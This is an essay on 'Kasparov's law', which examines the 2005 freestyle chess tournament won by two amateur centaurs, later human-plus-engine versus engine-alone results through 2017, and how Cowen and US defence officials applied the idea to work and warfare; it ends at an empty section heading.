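# Kasparov's law: "weak human + machine + better process"

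## Kasparov's sentence and the 2005 tournament behind it

Kasparov's law is a rule of thumb that a weak human with a machine and a good way of working with it can beat a much stronger machine, and can also beat a stronger human who works with a machine less well. Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, stated it in one sentence in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay in the *New York Review of Books* of 11 February 2010. He was looking back on an online chess tournament that two American amateurs had won in 2005. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the rule well beyond chess.

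### From Deep Blue to León

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching through its possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. It gives each position a numerical score and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Players compare their strength by Elo rating, a number that rises with good results and falls with bad ones. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average, 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points a game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half. A gap of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a gap of 1,000 points gives 0.997. Most club players are rated below 2000, while grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess, are typically rated around 2500 or above.

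In May 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in New York, a year after he had beaten it 4–2 (Chessprogramming wiki, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*). Kasparov has said that the idea of playing with a computer came to him while he was recovering from that defeat, but it seems to be a little older. ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* (2010) reprints an account of a game he drew against Viswanathan Anand in December 1996. He had considered a winning pawn move but rejected it because he couldn't make it work, while people in the press room found the win with an engine. The next day he told *Der Spiegel* that with a computer he would have had the whole line within five minutes, and he already called the format "advanced chess".

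He tried it in León, Spain, in 1998, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a PC beside the board and could consult it during the game. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov without computers, 4–0 by his own account and 5–1 by ChessBase's. He attributed the difference to the machines, which caught both players' tactical slips and so cancelled his advantage in calculation. Six games are weak evidence, but his explanation is plausible. It is also more modest than what he later wrote about 2005, since it implies only that a machine narrows the gap between two players, not that it reverses it.

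The following year at León, Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 under similar rules. ChessBase blamed Karpov's inexperience with computers, though Anand was also the stronger player by then.

### The sentence and its later wordings

Kasparov wrote in 2010 that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". What struck him more was that it had also proved superior to a strong human who had a machine but an "inferior process".

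Kasparov's sentence contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats a strong computer alone. Testing this requires comparing a centaur (chess players' word for one or more humans playing together with one or more engines) with an engine that plays whole games without human help. The second is that the same combination beats a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. Testing this requires comparing centaurs and knowing how each one worked, since "process" means the way a team divides the labour between human and machine and decides which answer to use.

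If engines became so strong that every human correction did harm, the first claim would be false. The second might well still be true, because an amateur who left the engine alone would beat a grandmaster who kept correcting it.

In June 2017, Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, remarked that Kasparov's idea had "become known as Kasparov's law." He was talking with Kasparov about Kasparov's new book, *Deep Thinking*, in a conversation that Talks at Google (2019) later released as a podcast. Neither man said who had coined the term. It was still in use in 2022, when an article on military AI in War on the Rocks used it as an established name.

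The wording also changed. In 2010 Kasparov used the past tense, "was", to report a result. In his TED talk in Vancouver that April, Kasparov (2017) used the present tense and called the sentence a "formulation" he had reached. In the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, the strong computer has become "a very powerful machine". In the 2010 essay he used the tournament to argue that talent is a misunderstood concept and that hard work and self-analysis deserve more credit, but in the TED talk his lesson was that people need better interfaces for coaching their machines. He told Hassabis that the human should be a good operator and a decent player, and that a strong player might even be a drawback, because he would use the machine to back up his own ideas.

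In an interview with Mols, in *Adding Humanity to Smart Machines*, Kasparov left out the comparison with a strong computer. He gave only the second claim, changed "superior" to "far superior", and said he was sure that it held "in all fields of human-machine cooperation". The omission may be an accident of conversation, but it fits his book. According to a review by Collins (2017), *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov repeats the second claim in the book and expects engines to improve until the human partner adds nothing. He therefore seems to have regarded the first claim as temporary, at least in chess.

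### The tournament

The PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament began on 28 May 2005 on Playchess, the online server of the German software company ChessBase. In freestyle chess, players may use any help, including engines, databases, books, friends and grandmasters. The name is now also used for a different game, in which the starting position is shuffled. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the tournament and also developed Hydra, a special-purpose chess computer that most people expected to win it. Nearly everything known about the tournament comes from ChessBase's own news pages. These are first-hand accounts, but ChessBase sells engines and wanted the format to succeed.

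ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes the format. Forty-eight entrants from twenty countries played a qualifier, and the top eleven advanced to the main event in early June, where titled players and leading computer teams brought the field to 43. They competed for eight places in the quarter-finals, which began a knockout stage of four-game matches. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move, which isn't long for people who have to run several computers and agree on how to interpret the output.

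An anonymous entry called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main event with 6.5 out of 8, finishing a full point ahead of everyone else both times. It eliminated Jörg Blauert, an international master (the title below grandmaster), in the quarter-final and the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev in the semi-final. Both played with computers. In the final it faced another grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with a colleague rated above 2600. ZackS won 2.5–1.5, with one win and three draws, and took the $10,000 first prize.

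By then there was a rumour that Kasparov himself was choosing the moves. *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that he denied it and added that even help from the devil would probably be within the rules.

ZackS turned out to be two young men from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton, 28, coached soccer and ran a snowboarding programme at a school. Zackary Stephen, 24, was a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics. Cramton's American rating was 1685. Stephen's was 1398 in ChessBase's report on the final and 1381 in the team's own account, which ChessBase published three days later as *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). ChessBase noted that some of their opponents were rated 1,000 points higher. Without computers, the weaker player in such a match would be expected to score about one point in three hundred games.

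They had three ordinary PCs, one belonging to Cramton's father. Their main engines were Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, which anyone could buy, and they occasionally consulted two others. They also had tablebases, which are files that list the perfect move in every position with only a few pieces left. They said that no titled player had helped them. Their own account is the only evidence for this, but nobody has produced evidence against it.

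### How ZackS chose a move

Before a game, Cramton and Stephen chose openings from their own repertoires, checked them against database statistics, and looked up what their opponent usually played. Stephen had tried out some of these openings in hundreds of games in the server's engine room, where people played their engines against each other.

Once the game had left their preparation, they listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer, drawn from their own experience of similar positions and from the consensus of the engines. Stephen then analysed a few lines while Cramton analysed others. When one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mostly those of Shredder and Fritz.

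The pair also allowed for the engines' weaknesses. They said they knew which kinds of position each program misjudged. All the programs also suffered from the horizon effect. An engine searches to a limited depth, so it misses a consequence that lies even one move beyond that depth. A human can help it see further by playing a line forward on the screen and letting it search again from there. Kasparov presumably meant this when he praised the pair's skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions.

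The third game of the final, the only one with a winner, shows most of this. In the first game Dobrov had surprised them with an opening he did not normally play, and they had found no good answer to it, so they switched to a backup. Stephen normally castled on move seven, but this time they played a bishop move first because they judged that Dobrov would then reply without much thought and enter the line they had studied most, which he did. On move 16 they played a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game some months earlier. At that point they had two minutes more on their clock than at the start, thanks to the 15-second increments, and Dobrov had used about six.

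On move 23 the pair overruled the engines, nearly all of which ranked h3 first, a quiet move by the pawn in front of White's king. They spent some time on h3 but moved the queen to e3 instead. They reasoned that Dobrov's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, and that with White's queen on e3 he would first have to move his own queen to a worse square. He moved his queen, and they played h3 on the next move.

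So the override changed the order of two moves, and it's hard to say what it gained. Stephen thought that Dobrov might have been lost, in practice, since about move 18. If so, the opening preparation won the game and the choice on move 23 was a refinement. Four moves later Fritz rated Black's position slightly better, but the team carried on with its plan, which turned out well. That is some evidence that they judged well when to distrust an engine.

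ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) describes a similar moment in the quarter-final against Blauert. The spectators' engines all recommended one rook move, but ZackS played a different one and made the recommended move three turns later, when it was much stronger. ZackS's own engines, however, might have found the better move with enough time to search.

The method had limits. They ran out of time in very complicated positions, and by their own account they probably had a lost position in the second game against Blauert. In the third, they had a good position but argued about how to play it and lost their advantage.

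### Did they beat the strong computers?

The main event allows a rough comparison, because every entry in the table below played eight games in the same field.

| Entry | Who or what was playing | Points out of 8 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs, three PCs | 6.5 | Won the tournament |
| V_Dobrov | Grandmaster, colleague, computers | 5.5 | Lost the final |
| Tank1 | Grandmaster Kosyrev, computer | 5.5 | Third place |
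| Dieb Fritz | Engine alone, four-processor server | 5 | Out in the quarter-final |
| Rentner2 | International master Blauert, computer | 5 | Out in the quarter-final |
| Ares01 | Hydra, 32 processors, some human intervention | 4 | Did not reach the quarter-finals |
| Zor_Champ | Hydra, 16 processors, alone | 3.5 | Did not reach the quarter-finals |
| Neverfail | Amateur, one PC | 3 | Did not reach the quarter-finals |

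The obvious test of the first claim is to compare ZackS with the Hydra that played alone, and their scores differ by three points. If roughly four games in ten end in draws, chance alone will separate two equally strong entries by about a point and a half over eight games. Three points is twice that, so the gap is probably real.

Dieb Fritz makes a better comparison, although Kasparov didn't mention it. It used the two engines ZackS relied on, Fritz and Shredder, but in multiprocessor versions on faster hardware and with no human choosing the moves. It scored a point and a half less than ZackS, which by itself could be luck, and then lost its quarter-final to Kosyrev, whom ZackS went on to beat. The evidence favors the first claim, for the engines of 2005. Nobody ran the obvious control, in which ZackS's three PCs would have played by themselves, with a mechanical rule for picking a move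 when the engines disagreed.

The other Hydra had twice the processors and some human help, but it still finished behind Dieb Fritz, which had neither. Hydra's team said the version was new, installed two days before the start and not fully tested. Its 4 points could reflect a strong machine with a bad process, or simply bugs. Kasparov's essay treats Hydra as a single machine playing alone, so it leaves this case out.

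Kasparov also wrote that Hydra was "no match for a strong human player using a relatively weak laptop". ChessBase's reports on the main event, the quarter-finals and the final don't describe such a game. They describe a grandmaster with "a lesser machine" completely outclassing a computer, but the grandmaster was Kosyrev and the computer was Dieb Fritz. Kasparov may have known of a game that ChessBase left out, since its reports don't identify who beat Hydra, but he more likely conflated two stories when he wrote the essay five years later. This makes little difference to the first claim, because the Hydra machines did fail, but the laptop line that people repeat has no support in the contemporary reports. The rest of his account is accurate: the winners were American amateurs using three computers, and other entrants had far more computing power.

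### Did process beat skill?

On 15 June, with four teams left, ChessBase tentatively concluded that the most powerful chess-playing entity on the planet was a grandmaster armed with a computer. Six of the eight quarter-finalists had been titled players with computers. The other two were Dieb Fritz and ZackS, which won the tournament on 19 June.

The results overall favour strong humans, but less than the figure of six in eight suggests, because only eleven of the 43 starters had come through the qualifier, which untitled players had to enter. The other 32 were titled players and leading computer teams, in proportions that ChessBase does not give, so titled players may have taken little more than their share of the places. The tournament established that one team of weak humans with machines could beat strong ones, but it does not indicate that such teams generally do.

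ZackS won convincingly. A single game decided the final, but by then ZackS had played more than twenty games, finished first in two separate stages and knocked out three titled opponents in a row. The Elo formula predicts a score of 6.5 out of 8 for a player rated about 250 points above the average opponent. Luck is a poor explanation for these results. The reason for the win is harder to establish, because the second claim attributes it to process but relies on the words "weak" and "inferior", which are both questionable.

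Stephen and Cramton were weak at chess but very probably among the strongest entrants at running engines, which was most of what the event required. When ChessBase asked Stephen for his chess credentials during the tournament, he answered that his main qualification was having played over 10,000 computer engine games on the server. Few grandmasters can have had comparable experience. On this reading, one kind of expertise beat another, and Kasparov's later remark that one wants a good operator describes the result better than "weak human" does.

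Konstantin Orfenov, an Englishman who entered as Neverfail, gives an idea of how an amateur without that background might fare. He had a PC about as good as any of ZackS's and scored 3 out of 8. His score is not clean evidence that the human's way of working matters, because his own computer had failed two days before the main event and a car crash put him in hospital on the event's second morning.

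Kasparov called the losers' process "inferior", but nobody measured it. ChessBase complained at the time that most of the quarter-finalists did not want to reveal their methods, and Kasparov's readers don't have Dobrov's account of the final, if he ever gave one. On the day of the final, ChessBase wrote that the grandmasters had been "working very efficiently with support from computers and human colleagues", which is the opposite of an inferior process. Kasparov seems to have inferred that their process was worse because they lost despite knowing more chess and having machines at least as good. He may have been right, but if losing is the only sign of a bad process, the second claim can never turn out false.

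Kasparov gave a version of the claim that could be tested in his conversation with Hassabis. He said that a strong player will instinctively try to make his own moves, which wastes the machine's strength. If that happened in 2005, the grandmasters should have overruled their engines more often than Cramton and Stephen did, and with worse results. The one grandmaster game that ChessBase analysed in detail hardly fits this explanation. Kosyrev beat Dieb Fritz by aiming for an endgame more than twenty moves away, in which the machine would be stuck with a bad bishop, and the commentator thought that only a human could have conceived the plan. Nobody counted how often players overruled their engines in the other games.

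## Human–computer teams against engines alone, 2006 to 2026

The PAL Group sponsored seven more freestyle tournaments after the one ZackS won, the last in April 2008. Ozymandias (2019), a Spanish competitor whose real name is Juan Molina, puts the prize money for all eight at $132,000. The money attracted grandmasters, programmers and people with access to very large computers. Entrants could let an engine play by itself, and many did, so the tournaments repeatedly tested the first claim.

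### The PAL/CSS events

In the main stage of the second event, in March 2006, the Indian programmer Vigi Varkey ran the engine Rybka on one ordinary PC and never intervened. Rybka scored 7.5 out of 8, a point and a half more than anyone else among 146 entrants. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, played in these events and reported on them for ChessBase. Nickel (2006) writes in *Freestyle tournament* that only 24 entrants let an engine play the whole stage without intervening, yet engines alone took four of the eight places in the final.

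This result may mean only that Rybka was better than a human with Fritz, even though it looks bad for the first claim. Most of the 24 were running Rybka, while Nickel assumed that most centaurs still used the older Fritz and Shredder. The organisers had also cut the thinking time to 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, which hurts people more than programs. Rybka's programmer, the international master Vasik Rajlich, played as a centaur with Rybka and finished behind Varkey in the main stage and ahead of him in the final.

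Zor_Champ, the Hydra entry that had played alone in 2005, won the final, now running on 64 processors. It isn't clear whether a human helped this time. Nickel's preview lists four of the finalists as centaurs and four as engines, which makes Hydra one of the engines, but after the final ChessBase wrote of a "team" driven by Hydra. If no human overrode Hydra's moves, an engine alone won a freestyle tournament within a year of ZackS's victory.

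Humans were still finding moves of their own. In Nickel (2006), *Brilliancy in computer assisted chess*, the Czech player Patrik Schoupal annotates a win by his team from the same event. He credits move 17, a quiet sideways queen move, to "pure human intervention". The queen was heading for the other side of the board to attack the king.

By the sixth event, in June 2007, about half of the 112 entrants let their engines play unattended. One of them, Mission Control, which ran Rybka on 32 processors, won the qualifier with 6.5 out of 8 and no losses. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) lists five unattended engines among the ten qualifiers, as one would expect if having a human made no difference.

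In the final, three weeks later, Rajlich and his wife Iweta, also an international master, won with 6 points out of 9. Mission Control came sixth with 4. Its first game, a loss to a centaur called Flyingfatman, shows how a centaur could still beat much more powerful hardware. Flyingfatman steered the game into a sharp opening and then played a fairly new move that wasn't in Mission Control's opening book. Rybka kept moving quickly. On move 24, after a short analysis with an engine, Flyingfatman found a bishop move that prepared a sacrifice several moves later. Mission Control could search about ten moves ahead, but at the critical point the sacrifice and the mating attack that followed were deeper than that. Two moves later it searched for eleven minutes and then resigned.

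Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, concludes that centaurs dominated the final. His own report makes this less certain, because Klosterfrau, one of the three "centaurs" who tied for second, had left the engine alone in seven of nine games. Mission Control's two-point deficit is also weak evidence, since with 62 per cent of games drawn, chance alone would separate two equal entries by about 1.3 points over nine rounds. Still, the final probably did suit centaurs, because the list of opponents was published and they had three weeks to prepare for each one.

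### Regan's analysis of the moves

Tournament scores are noisy, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the moves instead. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to analyze the games of all eight PAL/CSS tournaments. He divided these into 850 performances, each roughly one entry's games in one event, and compared them with 849 performances by engines alone from the same years. Half of the engine performances came from computer championships and half from CEGT, a group that tests engines in long matches.

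He used three measures:

- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice;
- the average error, meaning how much worse each move was than Stockfish's choice, by Stockfish's own scoring;
- the same error, scaled down in positions where one side was already well ahead.

Half the performances were from freestyle, so about 50 of the top 100 should have been freestyle if there were no difference. In the ranking for matching moves, 85 were. On each of the two measures of error, slightly fewer than half were.

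Both results can be right, because the match rate measures how often a player chooses Stockfish's move, while average error also reflects how much the other moves lose. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on 70 moves in 100 and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the other 30, for an average error of 0.03 pawns. A second player who matches on only 60 but loses a twentieth of a pawn on each of the other 40 has an average error of 0.02 pawns, and so plays better despite matching less often.

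Centaurs had a particular reason to match a later engine's moves, since someone who compares several engines will tend to play the move they agree on, and the later engine will probably choose it too. The engines in the CEGT matches, which did best on error, had more time than the players in most PAL/CSS events. They had two hours for their first 40 moves, while each side in those events had an hour for the whole game, plus a few seconds a move.

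I would not put much weight on the 85. The measures disagree, but the more basic problem is that Regan's freestyle group covers every PAL/CSS entry, including ones such as Mission Control. In the sixth event, about half of the "freestyle" players were engines alone.

Judging moves by an engine is also least reliable in the cases that matter most to the first claim. Stockfish usually spent less than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had. Regan argues that it can still measure the general quality of play, which is reasonable for averages. But when a human sees further than Stockfish does in 20 seconds, the method counts the human's move as a mistake.

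### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

Most of the funding ended after 2008. The next large event whose records distinguished centaurs from engines was the Freestyle Battle, which Nickel directed on the InfinityChess server from February to April 2014. Thirty invited players each played the others once, with 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, each player chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically.

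Nickel (2014) reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that, after 18 of the 29 rounds, the centaurs had scored 53.5 to 42.5 against the engines. He split the score by colour as follows:

| Centaurs played | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |
| Both | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The centaurs' score of 56 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points, or nearer 30 after adjusting for their having White more often. Equal sides would produce a split as uneven as 24 wins to 13 by luck about one time in ten, so the centaurs probably had a real but small advantage. These figures come from the count after 18 rounds, because The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) gives the final standings, in which Anson Williams's centaur team won with 20.5 points out of 29, but no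 final score between centaurs and engines.

The centaurs' advantage came almost entirely with White. They won 37 per cent of their White games against engines, while the engines won 21 per cent of theirs against centaurs. With Black the two groups did about equally badly. Nickel concluded that centaurs gained mainly by exploiting the opening, and that their advantage nearly vanished when they failed to do so. They also had no advantage against the strongest opposition. Cryptic, a private engine running on machines with up to 40 processor cores, won four, lost four and drew 22 of its 30 games against centaurs.

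According to Nickel, humans chose promising plans, often from the opening, and targeted the opposing engine's known weaknesses. They compared programs that disagreed and decided which lines deserved more time. But operating the computers took up clock time, and people made slips and misread the output. An engine playing alone also kept calculating during its opponent's turn, with no operator to interrupt it just before it found something useful.

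In round nine, Erdogan Günes, a centaur playing Black, could have started a winning attack on move 34 with a queen check. His engines rated the check as roughly equal, so he exchanged pieces and drew. Houdini, one of the best engines of the time, later needed 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish needed three. But when someone first entered the next few obvious moves on the board, Stockfish found the win in about half a minute. Kasparov had praised the same "coaching" in ZackS, and it would have worked here. Günes had the tools for it, but he relied on his engines' evaluation and spent three and a half minutes on the move.

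### The Ultimate Challenge of 2017

InfinityChess held its next $20,000 tournament in the spring of 2017. Zor, an engine alone, finished first and the best centaur third. Only the tie-break separated them, as the centaur, who played as Thomas_A_Anderson, wrote afterwards in Ozymandias's thread *$20,000 ICUC*. Another engine alone, Soloman, also tied for first. In the table Ozymandias posted after 20 rounds in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Zor and Soloman have 11.5 points and Anderson and several others have 11, but Ozymandias had altered some results to reflect the play better.

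Entrants could again switch between modes from round to round, and the organisers marked centaur games in their database. Ozymandias compared the marks with the time spent on each move and found eight errors: five centaur games were unmarked and three engine games were marked. In *$20,000 ICUC*, he says that he told Nickel, and that Nickel then deleted all the marks instead of correcting them. This is only his side of a quarrel. Eight errors in 781 games hardly matter to the tournament's result, and none involved the leaders.

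His corrected table allows a better comparison than the final placings do. Together, the centaurs scored 209.5 points from 425 games, or 49.3 per cent. The tournament paired players with similar scores, which pulls everyone's results towards 50 per cent, so a small difference wouldn't show in this total. It is more useful to compare the results of the seven entrants who played at least six games each way, presumably with much the same equipment. By performance rating, which allows for the strength of the opposition, three did better as centaurs and four did better when the engine played without human help.

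The participants disagreed about what this meant. Jef Kaan, who also played correspondence chess, said he still did better as a centaur because he could choose his own openings and pick an aggressive move when several engines rated it well. Ozymandias replied that much of Kaan's advantage in his wins had come from the opponent's opening book. He accepted that a centaur played better than an engine, but by so little that it had become a matter of style. Schoupal, who had been pleased with his human queen move in 2006, had given up on the idea. He wrote in the same thread by Ozymandias that engines could now draw alone and that no human could suggest anything they hadn't already found.

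### Does chess skill make a better centaur?

The best evidence for the second claim comes from a study by the management researchers Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023). They identified 112 rated chess players who had entered centaur or engine tournaments up to 2017, and compared their results in those tournaments with their results in ordinary chess.

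In ordinary games, a player with a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In 905 centaur games, the same advantage had no detectable effect on winning and only slightly reduced the chance of losing. Players whose results in earlier centaur games were one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win, and those earlier results were unrelated to ordinary chess strength.

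Krakowski and colleagues also found background information on 12 of the 20 people who had won centaur or engine tournaments. Ten had studied computing or data science and worked in it. Only six had an official chess rating, and they averaged 1,994, a good club player's rating.

Many strong players left over the years, which could explain the finding, but it also holds for 2005 to 2008 taken separately, and the average centaur in the 2005 sample was rated 2462. The tournament reports are consistent with it. Only two of about thirty titled players reached the final of the second PAL/CSS event, and no grandmaster qualified for the final of the sixth. In Nickel's rating list of July 2007, which covers only freestyle games, ZackS was rated 2616 after 65 games, while the grandmasters Tony Kosten and Petr Hába were each rated 2560. The gap is within the margin of error, but the two club players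 behind ZackS had kept up with grandmasters for two years.

The data support one half of the second claim well, that being strong at chess gave a centaur little or no advantage. The other half, that process made the difference, is less clear from these data. Krakowski and colleagues measured skill with engines mainly by past results, which would also reflect faster computers, a better opening book or more helpers. They also counted how many different engines a player had used, and players who had used more lost less often. This fits with process mattering, but the evidence is indirect, and nobody recorded how the teams divided the work or how often they overrode an engine.

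### When nearly every game is a draw

Draws made up 37 per cent of games in the main stage of the second PAL/CSS event, about 67 per cent in the Freestyle Battle and about 89 per cent in the Ultimate Challenge. In an engine tournament on the same server in August 2017, more than 90 per cent of games were drawn, even though each side had only 12 minutes.

Nearly everyone in the field believes that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. If so, a player can win only after the opponent makes a real mistake, and strong engines with good opening books now rarely make one. Thomas Zipproth, who builds such books, wrote that most wins in the Ultimate Challenge came from errors in the opponent's book or from games against the few weak entrants.

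This makes the first claim very hard to test. Suppose centaurs were better and won 60 per cent of decisive games. It would take about 100 decisive games to tell 60 per cent from 50 with reasonable confidence. That means about 160 games in total at the draw rate of 2006, about 900 if 89 per cent are drawn, and 5,000 if 98 per cent are.

Engines have improved a good deal since 2017. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which judges positions with a neural network, beat Stockfish in laboratory tests. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built the same way, won the engine championship in 2019. Stockfish won it back in 2020 after adding its own neural network, and has kept getting stronger. Human–computer teams have lost their main venue because InfinityChess has suspended its server.

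Correspondence chess is still played, and its international federation allows engines. Players have days for each move, which should give a human the best chance to contribute. In 2017, Kaan was already comparing the draws in freestyle chess with the draw problem in correspondence chess, and the great majority of games in recent correspondence world championship finals have been draws. Even the decisive games can't settle the first claim, because every entrant is a human with engines and no engine plays alone for comparison.

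By 2017 the human added nothing anyone could measure, but the record doesn't show that humans now make engines worse. Humans did cause some losses through mouse slips and bad time management, and Ozymandias's table understates these because he turned some of the resulting defeats into draws. A better interface would prevent most of these handling errors, so they don't show that human judgement does harm. Showing that would require evidence that overriding the engine turns draws into losses more often than into wins. Small effects in either direction are hard to see in the results, because an override that makes a position slightly better or worse usually doesn't change the outcome if the position is still a draw.

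Zipproth suggested making everyone start from risky openings such as the King's Gambit, so that fewer games would be drawn. Such games would be a fair test of the first claim for modern engines if both sides used the same engine and hardware and only one side had a human.

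## The argument from chess to work, war and AI safety

Most people who repeat Kasparov's sentence care more about whether people will stay useful once machines are better at their jobs than about chess. The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known argument from freestyle chess that many people would stay useful, and his book *Average Is Over* (2013) discusses the tournaments at length. In an interview that Farnam Street reproduces, he said that a practised human with a computer would mostly beat a computer alone, and he called this "a good metaphor" for much of the future job market. According to a review in The Daily Beast, he expected employers to want the skills of the best freestyle players, who know which program to consult, when to overrule it and where their own judgement is weak.

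Cowen's forecast depends on both of Kasparov's claims. If a team does no better than the machine alone, an employer has no reason to pay for the human. And if the old experts are also the best at working with machines, learning to do so won't help anyone else overtake them.

He didn't expect the first claim to hold for good, and within months of the book he wondered whether its time was already up. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he lists four things a human can do for an engine:

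- steer its search towards promising lines;
- notice where several programs disagree and have them look harder there;
- decide when a move deserves more time;
- prepare a trap in the opponent's opening book.

Cowen thought better engines would make most of these harder to exploit. Spotting disagreements between programs might stay useful longest, but the human would have to look deeper to find them, and it would be harder to know which program to trust once none had obvious weaknesses. He cited players on an online forum who believed humans no longer helped in 90-minute games, though they still did in correspondence chess. The players were probably a little early, since centaurs still had a small advantage at about that speed in the Freestyle Battle a few months later.

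Cowen then applied the same reasoning to jobs. Someone might train to help a program read medical scans and add value for thirteen years, with each year's improvement taking more effort. Then one day they would have "zero marginal product", meaning the program did just as well without them. People who cite freestyle chess as good news for workers tend to omit this argument.

### Military uses

In November 2015 Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, told an audience in California that Deep Blue's victory mattered less than that of "two amateur chess players using three PCs". Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015) reports the speech. Work was promoting a plan to use AI and autonomous systems to keep America's military lead over Russia and China. He got the chess idea at least partly from Cowen, whose book *Average Is Over* he describes in a Defense Department news report, *Work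 Details the Future of War at Army Defense College*. Two days after the speech, Paul Scharre of the think tank Center for a New American Security used the term "centaur warfighting" in a press note, *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), and traced the idea to chess.

In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work at the CNAS Inaugural National Security Forum* (2015), Work drew on the tournament to predict that authoritarian states would automate everything because they distrust their own people, and that America would beat them by using machines to make its soldiers more effective. One chess tournament can't support much of that prediction. He did exclude tasks that leave no time for a human, such as missile defence and cyber defence. This exception fits the chess evidence fairly well, because humans stopped helping in the fastest games first.

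He also said in March 2016 that the Pentagon would not let machines make lethal decisions except where events moved faster than human reactions (Pellerin 2016, *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War*). That policy could be justified even if the first claim were false, since people may want a human to be accountable for a killing whether or not the human makes the decision more accurate.

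Jason Matheny, then director of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, made a stronger claim than Work. In Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation* (2015), he says that "a mediocre human player with a mediocre chess computer" can beat any grandmaster and any top chess computer. He leaves out the better process, which was Kasparov's whole explanation for the amateurs' win.

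In *Weak Human, Strong Force*, an article in War on the Rocks, Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) bring the process back into the argument. They rely mainly on the second claim and draw conclusions about whom the armed forces should recruit and how to train them. They take "weak human" to mean someone who understands how the machine works but isn't an expert in its subject, so they want entrance exams to test data interpretation and machine logic. The results from freestyle chess give this some support, since a player's ordinary rating had little bearing on success.

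Their main example is a system that takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Early versions pulled up when there was no danger, and many pilots switched the system off. It became reliable, but most flights used it only after policy mandates and a turnover of pilots. They also mention a pilot in a research programme who disabled an AI agent before it had done anything, and they recommend removing operators who keep overriding the machine without cause. In both examples the human does best by leaving the machine alone, which is compatible with the second claim but doesn't support the first.

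They expect more of the human in intelligence analysis. Suppose a program detects refinery closures and delayed tankers in a hostile country and reports that the country is preparing economic blackmail. An analyst who knows which delays the program counted, and what else was happening in the country, might find a more innocent explanation. The analyst contributes information that the machine lacks, which a chess player can't do because both players and their engines see the whole board.

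### What Kasparov and Cowen have said since

Cowen put the first claim to Kasparov in April 2017, in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity (Ep. 22)*, asking whether a human with a set of programs was still better than the strongest single program. "There's no doubt about it," Kasparov said, although he added that it depended on the operator and that he was not a very good one. He said he would probably bet on a good operator with two or three machines against Rybka Cluster, which was Rybka running on many linked computers.

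Rybka was an easy opponent, because newer engines had overtaken it years earlier and the human in Cowen's question could consult two of them. In the Ultimate Challenge that spring, centaurs had no measurable advantage over engines alone. Kasparov expected the first claim to stop being true eventually, so he presumably thought it was still true then.

He also had an argument that didn't depend on chess. He told Mols that a translation program with 80 per cent accuracy might reach 95 but would never reach 100, and that "tiny bits of humanity" would make the difference. He may be right that some errors will always remain, but a person has to find an error before correcting it, and errors get harder to find as they become rarer.

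By June 2024 Kasparov's wording had softened. In Northeastern University's *Chess world champion Garry Kasparov says strengths of humans and AI can...* (2024), he says that someone who knows "how to get the best synergy" from an older computer can defeat a better player with a faster one. This repeats the second claim but drops the comparison with a computer playing alone. In a Washington Post interview excerpted in Friedel's *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026), he calls the machine "an amplifier" of good and bad, which doesn't require the human to improve its answers. He remains optimistic in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (2026), where he describes himself as the first "knowledge worker" of the AI era whose job a machine took, and argues that democracies need a positive vision of the technology.

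Cowen seems to have moved further. Athenaeum Review notes that readers of his latest book, on the history of economics and the coming AI revolution, may use an AI assistant instead of reading it. According to New Savanna (2026), a critic's blog, one of the book's examples is a DeepMind system that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The system has no human partner. The older view is still common, however. Fortune (2025) calls it conventional wisdom that centaurs will always beat AI alone, while reporting research against it.

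### Cyborg periods

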